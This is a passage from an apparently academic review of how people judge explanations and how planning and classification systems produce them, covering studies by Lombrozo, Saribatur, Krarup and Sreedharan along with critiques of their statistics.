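| 61 | concrete, or concrete with an irrelevant detail | 76 and 70 |
| 60 | concrete or abstract | 77 and 67 |
| 44 | concrete, or concrete with an irrelevant detail (new stories) | 75 and 74 |
| 36 | concrete but obscure, or abstract | 68 and 83 |

Irrelevant detail clearly lowered the ratings only in the experiment with Joe's bar, and even there the drop was small.

People preferred the abstract explanation when the concrete one used terms they were unlikely to know. For example, the concrete explanation for a warehouse fire was ethyl chloride, and the abstract one was "a highly flammable material". This resembles Clarke's morphine example, because most people can't tell from the substance's name why it was dangerous. People might have preferred "ethyl chloride, which is highly flammable" to both, but it wasn't an option.

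The results are weaker evidence against Strevens than they first seem. Anyone who hears about eight vodkas and three gins knows that Michael drank too much, so the concrete version conveys everything that the abstract one does. People who could see the figure of 37 degrees on the screen may also have found "a steep slope" careless. And the stories were about single events, whereas philosophers are mostly interested in regularities. In Kinney and Lombrozo's studies of general causal claims, people did on average prefer the simpler claim when the extra detail made no difference. Still, if irrelevant detail makes an explanation bad, it is strange that people cared so little about the detail of the edible plants.

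### One cause or several

An explanation can also be simple because it has few causes, and people sometimes like this simplicity too much. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

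Choosing the single disease is reasonable if all three diseases are rare and about equally common. So Lombrozo told another 144 people how common each disease was. In the most extreme condition, 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two are independent, the chance of having both is 610/750 × 620/750, or 67 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the single disease. Still, 39 per cent of people chose the single disease.

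| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease | Expected if choices matched the odds | Expected if people multiplied the odds by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 2 to 3 | 61% | 40% | 73% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 9% | 29% |

Lombrozo estimated that people acted as though the simpler explanation were about four times as probable as the frequencies implied, with a margin of error from 2.3 to 6. With only 18 people in each condition, the individual percentages are rough. (Someone who simply wanted the more probable diagnosis would never choose the single disease when the odds were against it.)

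In another experiment, 108 people learned the frequencies by looking at pictures of healthy and sick aliens. The bias was smaller, equivalent to a factor of about two, but it affected what people remembered. At odds of 1 to 2, 7 per cent of the aliens had the single disease. People who chose that disease as the explanation later estimated 19 per cent, while those who chose the pair estimated 8 per cent. Such overestimates appeared only when the simple explanation was improbable, and Lombrozo argues from this that the choice distorted the memory.

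The preference for one cause mostly disappeared when Lombrozo also told people how many aliens had both diseases. At odds of 2 to 3, only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent before. People seem willing to give up a lot of probability for simplicity when they have to work out the probability themselves, but much less when someone works it out for them.

In a study of everyday explanations, psychologists collected 24 answers to eight questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had 235 people rate one answer each. Here, by contrast, answers with more separate causes received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64), as did longer answers (0.60). These correlations are hard to interpret because the longer answers also seemed better written.

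In one experiment, psychologists combined two different answers to the same question. One question was why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. One answer cited exemptions for ethnic minorities and rural families, and another cited longer lives and wealthy couples who could afford the fines. Across six such questions, 75 of 90 people gave the combined answers higher average ratings than the single ones. The combined answers also contained more detail, so the experiment can't show whether people wanted more causes or just more detail. More worryingly, one explanation cited a fall in China's death rate, which had actually risen slightly.

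The two sets of results are compatible because Treda's diagnoses are competing explanations, while the reasons for China's growth can all be true at once. Either diagnosis fully explains the symptoms, so a second disease only adds another claim that could be false. Readers of the answers about China probably assumed that all the causes were real, and each extra cause made the growth seem more inevitable.

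*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, supports this reading. People preferred a single cause most strongly when there were two independent effects, as with Treda. The preference was weaker when the alternative was two causes that jointly produced one effect, and it reversed in another arrangement. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, similarly note that simpler explanations are generally more probable before the evidence comes in but often explain the evidence less well.

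### What a story can do

Suppose someone asks why you moved to New Jersey. You could answer that unemployment had risen in Michigan while your industry was growing on the East Coast. Or you could say that you met a friend in a bar who had just lost her job, and that you then started to worry, looked around and found a good position in New Jersey. Aronowitz and Lombrozo, in *Abstractive Explanation, Experiential Explanation*, call the first answer abstractive because it relates the move to a general pattern, and the second experiential because it follows the order of someone's experience. The detail about the bar fits in the experiential explanation but would be out of place in the abstractive one.

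Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that stories help people run mental simulations. If you hear that a woman went to a beach wedding in a bathing suit and found everyone else in formal clothes, you can easily imagine how she felt. Her feelings are harder to imagine if you hear only that she discovered a false belief that had led her to break a social norm. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. It includes studies in which people remembered concrete text better and scored higher on comprehension tests. They also accept that vivid simulations can mislead.

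They also argue that stories preserve details that may matter later. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described H.M., a patient with severe memory problems, and attributed the problems to damage in and around the hippocampus. Researchers later found damage elsewhere in H.M.'s brain and linked many of the problems to it. The original general explanation is now mainly of historical interest, but the account of what H.M. could and couldn't do is still useful. This is similar to the flower with smooth leaves, where a detail became relevant when a new kind of case appeared.

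The wedding example supports the use of stories better than H.M.'s case does. The correction in his case came from further study, and ordinary clinical notes could have preserved the same details that a story would. Aronowitz and Lombrozo reply that a story, unlike a mere description, organises the details around a why-question. But whoever organises the details also has to select them, and may leave out some that a later theory needs.

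### What the choice of detail conveys

Listeners also draw conclusions about a speaker from how much detail the speaker includes. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I’ll tell you what you value*, imagine two teachers who have seen these pass rates for a maths test:

| Recent immigrant population | Majority-white schools | Majority-non-white schools |
|---|---|---|
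| Small | 60% | 45% |
| Large | 25% | 10% |

One teacher says that attending a school with a small recent immigrant population improves maths performance, and the other says the same but specifies a majority-white school. As with the headache medicines, the extra detail matters only at some thresholds. A teacher who wants at least 50 per cent of students to pass has to distinguish schools where 60 per cent pass from schools where 45 per cent do, but a teacher who would accept 30 per cent doesn't. So a listener who knows the figures can infer that the teacher who mentioned race probably has the higher threshold.

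Kinney and Lombrozo predict that people who know any two of three things (the speaker's values, the data and the level of detail) can infer the third. "Values" here means whatever guides the speaker's decisions, moral or otherwise. For example, if a teacher with the 50 per cent threshold leaves race out, a listener who hasn't seen the figures should guess that schools with few recent immigrants do well whatever their racial composition. The results of four experiments with 1,323 people agreed with these predictions.

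People make these inferences because they assume that speakers include a detail only if they have a reason to. So an explainer who adds details merely because people like them will mislead its audience. If a bank's program mentions an applicant's postcode only to make its answer more specific, the applicant will reasonably conclude that the postcode affected the decision.

### Is it a mistake to like detail?

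Whether extra detail is useful depends partly on what the listener wants to do next. Someone who wants to prevent car crashes needs to know what many crashes have in common, but an insurer wants to know as much as possible about one crash. A nearby hospital may explain why the ambulance came so quickly, even though it doesn't explain the crash. Detail can also be a sign of knowledge, since a witness who can list what someone drank was probably there.

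Simplicity may be useful in a similar way. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) consider whether people use it to estimate probabilities they don't know. This would make sense for diseases, because most are rare and having one is usually more likely than having two.

But these signs are unreliable. People value neuroscience in explanations of behaviour even when it explains nothing. In the Reddit study, perceived writing quality predicted an answer's rating almost as well (0.79) as how well its parts fitted together (0.82). A fluent writer who includes a few precise figures can easily score well on both and still be wrong.

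Ratings can't show whether the details people like help them understand. The psychologists who used the Reddit answers asked people how much they had learned, but didn't test them. A better experiment would be to tell some people that the hill slid because it had a 37-degree slope and 13 per cent vegetation cover, tell others that it was steep and sparsely covered, and then ask both groups which of several other hills are likely to slide. If abstraction helps people understand, the group without the figures should make better predictions, even if the other group is happier with its explanation.

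## Machine explanations that remove or group detail

Saribatur and colleagues, who devised the rule about scented flowers, have already run an experiment much like the one with the hills, but about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. They gave people explanations with more or less detail and then tested the people on new specimens. They used a formal definition of irrelevance to decide what to leave out, so the results are also evidence about whether machines can usefully simplify their own explanations.

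### Which details a program can drop

The flower rule comes from a program in answer set programming, a language in which a programmer states the rules of a problem. Given the facts of a case, a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits the rules, and each set is called an "answer set". Another tool, xclingo, can list the rules and facts that led to a conclusion. For a flower that grows in water and has a scent, removal and grouping change the list as follows.

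| Full explanation | After removal and grouping |
|---|---|
| It has spiky leaves. | (removed) |
| It needs water, because its habitat is water. | It needs water, because its habitat is water or mud. |
| Its head is larger than its leaves. | Its head is larger than its leaves. |

The short rules must agree with the long ones about all three flowers in the example. Sand therefore can't be merged with water and mud, because the short rules would then classify the flower in sand as needing water and having a scent. The size of the head can't be removed either, because it is the only detail that stops the flower in mud from being classified as having a scent.

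Researchers have also tried a looser standard and a stricter one. *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (2020) requires only that the short program keep every correct answer, and allows it to add false ones. A program that ignored the size of the head could give two answers for the flower in mud, one with a scent and one without, and still meet this standard. An explanation based on the answer with a scent would give reasons for a scent that the flower doesn't have.

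The stricter standard requires the two programs to agree whatever facts someone adds, so even the leaves have to stay in the rule. *Beyond Uniform* (Knorr, Saribatur and Gonçalves, 2026) gives an example where this standard blocks a reasonable grouping. A student takes either a course on knowledge representation or a software seminar, and anyone who takes the course has done an AI course. Grouping "knowledge representation" and "AI course" as "core course" seems natural.

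If we add the fact that the student takes knowledge representation, the program has no reason to suggest the seminar. If we add only that the student has done an AI course, the seminar is still possible. Grouping turns both facts into "the student has done a core course", and no set of rules can give two different results for the same fact. To solve this, Knorr and colleagues propose requiring agreement only for the kinds of fact that people will enter. Nobody would enter "AI course", because the program derives that fact.

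In their experiment, Saribatur and colleagues listed the cases in which the short rules had to give the correct answer. This is easy in a laboratory, but elsewhere someone has to know in advance which cases will come up.

### Testing the shorter explanations

The experiment had eight flowers, eight mushrooms and eight cacti, each with a table of six attributes. People first saw two specimens that had a property, such as a scent or slow growth, with an explanation for each. The full explanation for one cactus was that it grew slowly because it was adaptive (it had many arms and was short), its shape was not leaf-like, and it had flowers, a thick stem and few spines. People then classified, without explanations, the other six specimens, half of which had the property.

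Each person read the full explanations or versions with removal, grouping or both. Random assignment happened to produce very uneven groups.

| Explanations | People | Accuracy, compared with full explanations | Speed, compared with full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | | |
| Grouping only | 19 | higher (*p* = 0.009) | no significant difference |
| Removal only | 15 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
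| Both | 44 | higher (*p* = 0.016) | faster (*p* = 0.018) |

(These groups add up to 97 people, although the paper reports 99.)

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping details improves understanding and that removing them reduces effort. The evidence about removal comes entirely from the 44 people whose explanations did both. They were faster than the people whose explanations only grouped details (*p* = 0.017), which suggests that removal saves time, since the explanations differed only in that respect. Removal alone produced no significant gain in speed or accuracy, but that group had only 15 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain.

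The accuracy result is also fragile. The overall difference between the four groups was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Four groups allow six pairwise comparisons, and if the figures in the accuracy column are not corrected for this, neither meets the stricter threshold of about 0.008. In *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and colleagues reported an earlier pilot study of 71 students with nearly the same design, in which neither grouping nor removal had a significant effect. They suspected this was because the students had to judge whether mushrooms were "dangerous", and people may say yes just to be safe. They also thought the full explanations might already have been easy to follow. Both guesses are sensible, and the later study used more neutral properties. But it is too early to rely on the benefit of grouping when the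 only significant result of the two studies was so close to the threshold.

Grouping may also help by giving learners more information, apart from any benefit of simplicity. From an explanation that mentions "water or mud", learners can see that either would do, which they couldn't learn from one that mentions only "water". The grouped explanation is more abstract, but it gives them more information about flowers they haven't seen yet. To separate this effect from that of simplicity, researchers could give another group of participants the full explanation with a note that mud would have led to the same result.

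Removal doesn't have this advantage, because if an explanation leaves out spiky leaves, the reader can't tell whether the leaves never matter or whether every flower so far happened to have the right kind of leaves. Saribatur and colleagues compare this with recognising a Siamese cat by its eye colour rather than its whiskers, since all cats have whiskers. They suggest people may not have realised that the explanations left out features the specimens shared.

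This didn't matter in the test, because Saribatur and colleagues had used all eight specimens of each kind, including the six that people had to classify, to work out which details were irrelevant. As a result, none of the removed details changed the answer for any specimen people saw. The experiment shows how shorter explanations work in the most favourable situation, when whoever shortened them knew every future case.

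Neither removing nor grouping detail significantly changed people's confidence, and people rated all the explanations about equally useful. They had some sense of when they were right, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones. But the groups that did better didn't notice that their explanations were better. If this result holds up, designers who choose between explanations by asking users which is more useful could miss a real improvement, even if users had no preference for concrete detail.

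### Relaxing a condition until two plans cost the same

Saribatur and colleagues remove details that don't affect the answer. Someone who asks why a planning program chose one truck rather than another wants to know which details affected the choice. *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find them. The method removes conditions from the problem until both trucks do equally well, then gives the removed conditions as the reason.

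In their example, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. The drive from the depot takes 20 minutes to the butcher and 10 to the grocer, and the drive between the two shops takes 15. Meat spoils after 22 minutes unless it is in a refrigerated truck. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the best plan. The refrigerated truck goes to the grocer first and finishes in 25 minutes.
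2. Require what the user suggested, and plan again. If the ordinary truck went to the grocer first, the meat would spoil on the way, so it goes to the butcher first and takes 35 minutes.
3. Relax a condition in both versions of the problem, and plan again. If meat never spoiled, the ordinary truck could also go to the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes.
4. If the two plans now cost the same, give the relaxed condition as the reason. The refrigerated truck was better because meat spoils after 22 minutes.

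If no single condition is enough, the method tries combinations. It can drop the requirements for an action, let an action take any length of time, or let a scheduled event, such as the meat spoiling, happen at any time.

Researchers in this field call the relaxed problem an abstraction of the original. Every plan that solves the original problem must also solve the relaxed one, though the relaxed problem may have new solutions too. This method also works by removal, but its aim is the opposite of the flower program's. It searches for conditions whose removal makes a difference, so if removing a condition changes nothing, that condition is irrelevant and the method continues searching.

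### How much of the gap a condition explains

In 2026, Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, added two measures. Let *o* be the cost of the original plan and *a* the cost of the alternative, and let *o*′ and *a*′ be the costs after relaxing a condition. Then

convergence = 1 − |*o*′ − *a*′| / |*o* − *a*|

perturbation = |*o* − *o*′| / *o*.

Convergence is the share of the gap that disappears. Perturbation is the change in the cost of the original plan, as a share of that cost. The best explanations have a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0, because they account for the whole gap without altering the plan the user asked about.

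In an invented example, a van makes a delivery in 30 minutes, and the user asks why the planner didn't choose the lorry, which would take 50. The van queues for 10 minutes at a bridge. The lorry is too heavy for the bridge and would have to take a longer road.

| Condition relaxed | Van (minutes) | Lorry (minutes) | Convergence | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | | |
| Weight limit on the bridge | 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
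| Driving takes time | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Speed limit on the longer road | 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Paperwork at the depot | 25 | 45 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Queue at the bridge | 20 | 50 | −0.5 | 0.33 |

For example, the gap for the speed limit shrinks from 20 minutes to 10, so convergence is 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. The weight limit is clearly the best explanation. "Because driving takes time" also closes the gap, but only by removing nearly the whole job. The paperwork delays both vehicles equally, so it doesn't explain the gap. If the alternative is impossible, the method assigns it a very high cost so that the formulas still work.

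Krarup and colleagues treat convergence as if it could never fall below 0, but it does in the last row. The queue delays only the van, so removing the queue widens the gap to 30 minutes. A condition like this affects the comparison, but it is a reason against the van, and none of their four categories covers it.

A condition can also matter and still score 0. Suppose the lorry is too tall for the bridge as well as too heavy. Lifting either limit alone leaves it on the longer road for 50 minutes, so each limit scores 0, even though lifting both would let the lorry use the bridge. The method therefore has to try combinations of conditions.

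Even the best-scoring explanation may not be sensible. When Krarup and colleagues ran their original method on the problem with the meat, 489 of the 585 combinations it tried made the two plans about equally good. Eight of these were the best possible, because they relaxed the fewest conditions and changed the original plan the least. The first of the eight that the program found dropped the requirement that goods be in a truck. The refrigerated truck could then stay at the depot and keep the meat cold while the ordinary truck delivered it. This reasoning is valid for the relaxed problem, but a dispatcher wouldn't explain the choice of truck by saying that the meat has to be in a truck.

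### How people explain the same kind of plan

To find out which conditions people mention, Krarup and colleagues gave 20 people four tasks and asked two questions about each, collecting 160 written explanations. One task was a version of the meat delivery with a third truck. The others involved a satellite taking pictures, a settlement building houses, and a rover collecting samples. People saw the best plan, then either saw a worse plan or were told that no plan was possible under some new constraint, and had to explain why.

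Two coders noted every property of the task that an explanation gave as a reason. They found 265 in all, with at least one in 151 of the 160 explanations (94 per cent). Krarup and colleagues then relaxed each property in a computer model of the task and calculated its convergence and perturbation.

| Effect of relaxing the property | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the whole gap, and the original plan costs the same | 127 | 48% |
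| Closes the whole gap, but the original plan becomes cheaper | 32 | 12% |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 | 22% |
| Closes none of it | 48 | 18% |

Sixty per cent of the properties that people cited accounted for the whole difference between the plans. The coders also judged that 123 explanations gave a cause, while the other 37 only described how the plans differed.

Krarup and colleagues expected people to give a single cause, as people often do when they choose between competing diagnoses. Of the 151 explanations, 71 gave a single cause and 80 gave two or more, so the study doesn't support that hypothesis (*p* = 0.26).

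### What the coding scheme counts

Krarup and colleagues take the 94 per cent as evidence that people explain plans by abstraction, but almost any answer would have counted as an abstraction. One person explained that the rover had to drive three times on one path and only twice on the other, and that the first path took five minutes longer. The coders classed this as a description, not a cause, yet still recorded an abstraction because it mentioned driving time, which can be relaxed in the model. Someone who recited every step of the plan would have been credited with several abstractions despite leaving nothing out.

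The figure therefore shows mainly that people who have to explain a delivery mention something about it. Krarup and colleagues tested the figure against a chance level of 50 per cent. They acknowledge that the study's design may make some outcomes seem more likely than others, but say they had no earlier evidence for setting a different level. Lack of earlier evidence is a poor reason to choose 50 per cent when the coding scheme makes a much higher figure likely.

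To show that people abstract, the study would have to compare the facts they mentioned with those they could have mentioned. This is possible because each task has a written description with a limited number of facts. If people consistently left out the facts that made no difference and kept the others, that would be good evidence of abstraction.

The result that 60 per cent of cited properties closed the whole gap is more informative, because people could have got this wrong, but it has a similar problem with its baseline. In the six problems in the 2024 paper by Krarup and colleagues, between 3 and 84 per cent of combinations closed the gap, depending on the problem. Given that range, 60 per cent could be impressive for one task and unremarkable for another. These figures don't give the right baseline either, though, because they are for combinations rather than single properties and the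 problems were not identical to those in the study. The tests also treat the explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight.

The scores also depend on how the coders translated people's words. In the satellite task, "both instruments have to be calibrated" counted as closing the whole gap, while "it takes additional time to calibrate the instrument" counted as irrelevant. The first was translated as removing the need to calibrate, and the second as only making calibration take no time. The people who wrote these answers may well have meant the same thing.

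Finally, Krarup and colleagues scored each cause separately. A person who said that the lorry was too heavy and too tall for the bridge would have received two scores of 0, even though the explanation was complete. Separate scoring probably also lowered scores in the building task, though by less. When asked why two big houses take longer than two small ones, people mentioned the time to gather, load and unload the extra iron, each of which accounts for only part of the delay.

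### Should a planner give the reasons that people give?

Most of the irrelevant causes came from one question about the satellite, which has two instruments. The first takes only infrared pictures, and the second takes both infrared and visible ones. The job includes a visible picture, so the second instrument is needed anyway, and the best plan uses it for every picture. The question was why using the first instrument for one of the infrared pictures takes longer.

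People cited a plausible but irrelevant cause, the time it takes to switch the extra instrument on, calibrate it and switch it off. The satellite can do all three while it is doing something else, so making them instantaneous doesn't shorten the plan. Of the 42 properties cited for this question, 27 were irrelevant, which is more than half of the irrelevant causes in the study.

A machine that imitated these answers would give a plausible but unfaithful explanation. An engineer who believed it might pay for an instrument that starts up faster, only to find that the job takes just as long. The machine should test its explanation, because it can relax the start-up time and plan again to see whether the gap closes. People working in their heads can't easily do that.

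Krarup and colleagues recommend explanations that close the whole gap, don't change the original plan's cost and contain as few conditions as possible, rather than explanations that copy the mistakes. The first two recommendations are sound but hardly needed a user study, since an explanation that doesn't close the gap would be incomplete even if everybody gave it.

The recommendation to use as few conditions as possible conflicts with how people explained their answers. In the first question about the trucks, 20 people cited 41 properties between them. One person wrote that the meat would spoil in the unrefrigerated truck after 21 minutes (the limit in this version), so the truck had to go to the butcher first, which was a longer drive. These are steps in a single explanation, and relaxing any one of them would remove the difference being explained. A program that looks for the smallest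 explanation will give only one step and leave the listener to work out the rest.

*Finding Human-Aligned Abstractions Efficiently for Explaining Plan Quality Differences*, by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, puts the recommendations into practice in a follow-up system designed to speed up the search, which had taken nearly three hours to find its first explanation in one of the 2024 problems. The new program skips any combination that contains a smaller one that already works. It also uses the fact that relaxing more conditions can never raise a plan's cost. Once the original plan's cost has dropped, further relaxation can't restore it, so there is little point in continuing.

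The program can also use a rule of thumb to decide what to try first. The fastest rule was to start with the relaxations that changed the fewest actions in the original plan. The program then took 218 seconds on average to find a first explanation, compared with 323 seconds without any rule. Another rule, which starts with the relaxations that leave the smallest gap, took 232 seconds but found more explanations per problem.

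These tests measured only how quickly the program found explanations and how many it found. Krarup and colleagues chose the constraints at random instead of taking them from real users' questions, and they did not have anyone read the explanations. They acknowledge that people may not be satisfied with explanations that resemble their own, and plan to test this. They also overstate the user study's findings when they say it found that people tend to use fewer abstractions.

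The new criteria may not exclude the explanation that meat has to be in a truck, either. That explanation relaxes a single condition, closes the gap and changes the cost of the original plan as little as any other explanation does. The user study provides better evidence against it. When people explained why the unrefrigerated truck took longer, driving time appeared in 16 explanations, refrigeration in 12 and the meat spoiling in 11. No one gave the need to have the meat in the truck as the reason. A planner could first test which conditions close the gap and then use records of people's explanations to choose among them, so that the facts come from the planner and only the wording comes from people.

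Even then, frequency is only a rough guide to what a particular person needs to hear. Someone who knows that the ordinary truck has no refrigeration needs to be told that the meat spoils after 22 minutes, while someone who already knows that but thinks both trucks are refrigerated needs to be told that the ordinary one isn't.

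## What the listener already assumes

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a warehouse robot that carries packages to a chute and sometimes detours to its docking station. A new employee wonders why. The robot recharges there, but hearing this won't help if the employee thinks the battery is full. Fragile boxes also have to go to the station for a check, so an employee who has confused the box codes may be puzzled when the robot drives past the station.

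If the robot presented its whole model of the warehouse, the employee would have to find the one useful fact in it.

### Correcting as little as possible

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat an explanation as a correction to the listener's mental model, and call the process model reconciliation. The machine needs two models of the task, the one it plans with and an estimate of the person's. It then works as follows:

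1. Find the best plan in the machine's own model.
2. Check whether the estimate of the person's model allows a better plan. If it doesn't, there is nothing to explain.
3. If it does, list the differences between the two models.
4. Correct the estimate in one respect, then in two, and so on, until no other plan looks better than the machine's.
5. Tell the person those corrections.

In symbols, let *π* be the machine's plan, *M* the estimate of the person's model and *E* a set of corrections. The machine looks for the smallest *E* such that

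*C*(*π*, *M* + *E*) = *C*\*(*M* + *E*).

The left side is the cost of the machine's plan in the corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model.

Their example is Fetch, a robot with an arm and a torso that it can raise. Before it moves, Fetch has to tuck in its arm and also has to lower its torso, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block across a room, the robot therefore picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves, and puts the block down. Suppose that each action takes the same effort, and that a person watching knows none of these three facts. The table shows what the person would think after learning some of them.

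| What the person learns | Best plan in the person's view | Robot's plan in the person's view |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | pick up, move, put down | wastes a step |
| moving requires a tucked arm | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| moving requires a low torso | pick up, crouch, move, put down | won't work |
| tucking lowers the torso | pick up, move, put down | wastes a step |
| both requirements | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | won't work |
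| tucked arm required, and tucking lowers the torso | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |
| low torso required, and tucking lowers the torso | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | equal best |
| all three facts | pick up, tuck, move, put down | best |

The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns from the manual that the torso must also be low, the plan they had accepted will look wrong because it doesn't include crouching. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation, which still works whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. In this case, the stricter explanation needs two facts, and one must be that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

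In one study, after seeing explanations of this kind, most people could tell whether a robot's route was valid and whether it was the best available. In another, people explained a plan to someone with a different map. When the researchers asked them to be brief, most gave the smallest sufficient explanation.

### Finding out what the person thinks

The method depends on the estimate of the person's mental model, which a robot can't observe directly. Sreedharan and colleagues imagine a robot in a damaged building and a commander outside who may be wrong about four things, such as whether a path is open. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible mental models. The robot can look for an explanation that works for all sixteen, though this may include things the commander already knows. It can also ask the commander questions. In their example, a single question about a collapsed path can show that the commander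 already has reason to accept the plan, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything.

For the warehouse robot, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing other people the robot's movements together with various facts, asking them which movements make sense, and training a program to predict their answers. The method only works if those people share the new employee's assumptions.

All these methods look for facts that the person lacks or has wrong, but people also fail to use facts they know. A driver who knows that ice is slippery may plan a turn as though the ice weren't there. Comparing the driver's knowledge with the machine's would show no difference, and so nothing to explain.

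*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* tries to detect this kind of neglect from behaviour. It starts from value-guided construal, the theory that people represent only what is worth the effort, and adds a term for habits of attention. The probability that a driver in situation *s* has the set of objects *C* in mind is

*P_λ*(*C* | *s*) ∝ exp(VOR(*s*, *C*) + *H_λ*(*s*, *C*)),

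where VOR is the value of representation and *H_λ* is the habit term. If the weight for ice is −10, for example, each ice patch in *C* lowers the score by 10. The method then searches for the weights *λ* that make the driver's actual route most likely, allowing for every set of objects the driver might have had in mind.

In a simple grid world, a car that drives onto ice has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. A simulated driver with a weight of −10 for ice drove over the first of two patches but not the second. Another, with a weight of −100, drove over both and risked hitting parked cars. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual way to interpret behaviour, infers what the driver wants on the assumption that the driver sees everything. It can explain these routes only if the driver likes ice or acts partly at random. Even with both explanations allowed, it reproduced the routes poorly.

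Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but it recovered those for parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so high that most drivers took parked cars into account whatever their habits. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

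So far, the test has used only simulated drivers. They followed the same theory that the method assumes, so the results show that the inference works if the theory is right. They also chose what to attend to once, at the start, whereas real drivers change what they attend to on the way.

### What "why not?" reveals

A machine can avoid much of this guesswork by assuming that the person's model is correct but less detailed than its own. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* traces this idea to *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018). The person's model is then an abstraction of the machine's, by removal. If Λ is the set of facts that the person leaves out, the machine deletes them from the starting situation, the goal and every action *a*:

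*a*′ = ⟨pre(*a*) \ Λ, adds(*a*) \ Λ, dels(*a*) \ Λ⟩.

Here pre(*a*) contains the conditions that action *a* requires, adds(*a*) contains the facts it makes true, and dels(*a*) contains the facts it makes false. The backslash means "without".

As with the relaxed delivery problem, the machine's own plan still works in the reduced model, but so do many plans that are actually impossible. When the person asks "why not X?", the machine looks for the smallest set of facts that makes X fail when added back to the model.

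Suppose the dispatcher from the meat delivery thinks only about where the trucks and goods are, while the planner also tracks fuel, drivers' hours and the freshness of the meat. The dispatcher asks why the ordinary truck doesn't go to the grocer first. This method restores the missing details until the dispatcher's alternative fails. Here it needs to restore only freshness, because the meat would spoil on the way, and neither fuel nor drivers' hours would rule out the route. If the dispatcher asked why the same driver couldn't do another round in the evening, the same search might restore drivers' hours instead. Krarup and colleagues' method differs in that it removes conditions until two plans cost the same.

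Restoring a fact also restores every rule that mentions it, so someone who had never thought about Fetch's torso would learn that it must be low and that tucking lowers it. They would then avoid the misunderstanding in the table.

The machine can safely underestimate what the person knows, since at worst it repeats something familiar. False beliefs are harder to handle. If the dispatcher wrongly thinks the refrigerated truck is at the garage, the machine can still show why the ordinary truck won't do, but its own plan will look impossible until the dispatcher asks about the plan too.

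*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) assumes that the user already knows the machine's model. Its method adds the user's alternative to the problem as a constraint and plans again. This suits someone who has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them. A dispatcher who had never considered that meat spoils would see that the new plan was slower but still not know why.

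### Comparing an explanation with one's own

The facts at issue with a planner can be put into words, but many explanations of image classifiers contain no words. The most common kind, a saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier's answer, and viewers have to draw their own conclusions from it.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed an account of how viewers do this. People begin by expecting the AI to answer as they would themselves. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift towards the answer whose map matches better. In symbols,

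*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ *P*(*c* | *x*) × exp(−*λ*(1 − sim)),

where *x* is the picture, *e* the map and *c* a possible answer. *P*(*c* | *x*) is what people expect without a map, sim is the similarity between the map and the one they would draw for *c*, and *λ* sets how strongly similarity counts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture shows a toaster, and people give an 80 per cent chance that the AI will call it a toaster and a 20 per cent chance that it will say "quill". The map's similarity to the one they would draw is 0.3 for a toaster and 0.8 for a quill. With *λ* = 5, the chance of "quill" rises to 75 per cent.

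Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 pictures, 59 of which a standard image classifier had mislabelled. People had to predict which of two labels the classifier had chosen. The analysis included 41 people who saw only the pictures and 46 who also saw the maps. Another 137 marked the regions they considered important for one label or the other.

Without maps, people expected the classifier to give the correct label 73 per cent of the time. Maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points for pictures the classifier got wrong, and made them slightly worse for pictures it got right. For 33 of the 89 pictures, people made worse predictions with the map than without it.

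The theory's predictions for each picture had a correlation of 0.86 with people's success. This figure, which was not part of the preregistered analysis, overstates the evidence for the theory. People mostly expect the correct label, so they will do well on pictures that the classifier gets right and badly on the others, whatever the maps look like. Stronger evidence is that the theory outperformed a version of itself that ignored the maps (*p* = 0.006). But Yang and colleagues compared the maps with the average of other people's drawings, so they didn't show that individuals use the map they would have drawn themselves.

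### Algorithms that match a familiar idea

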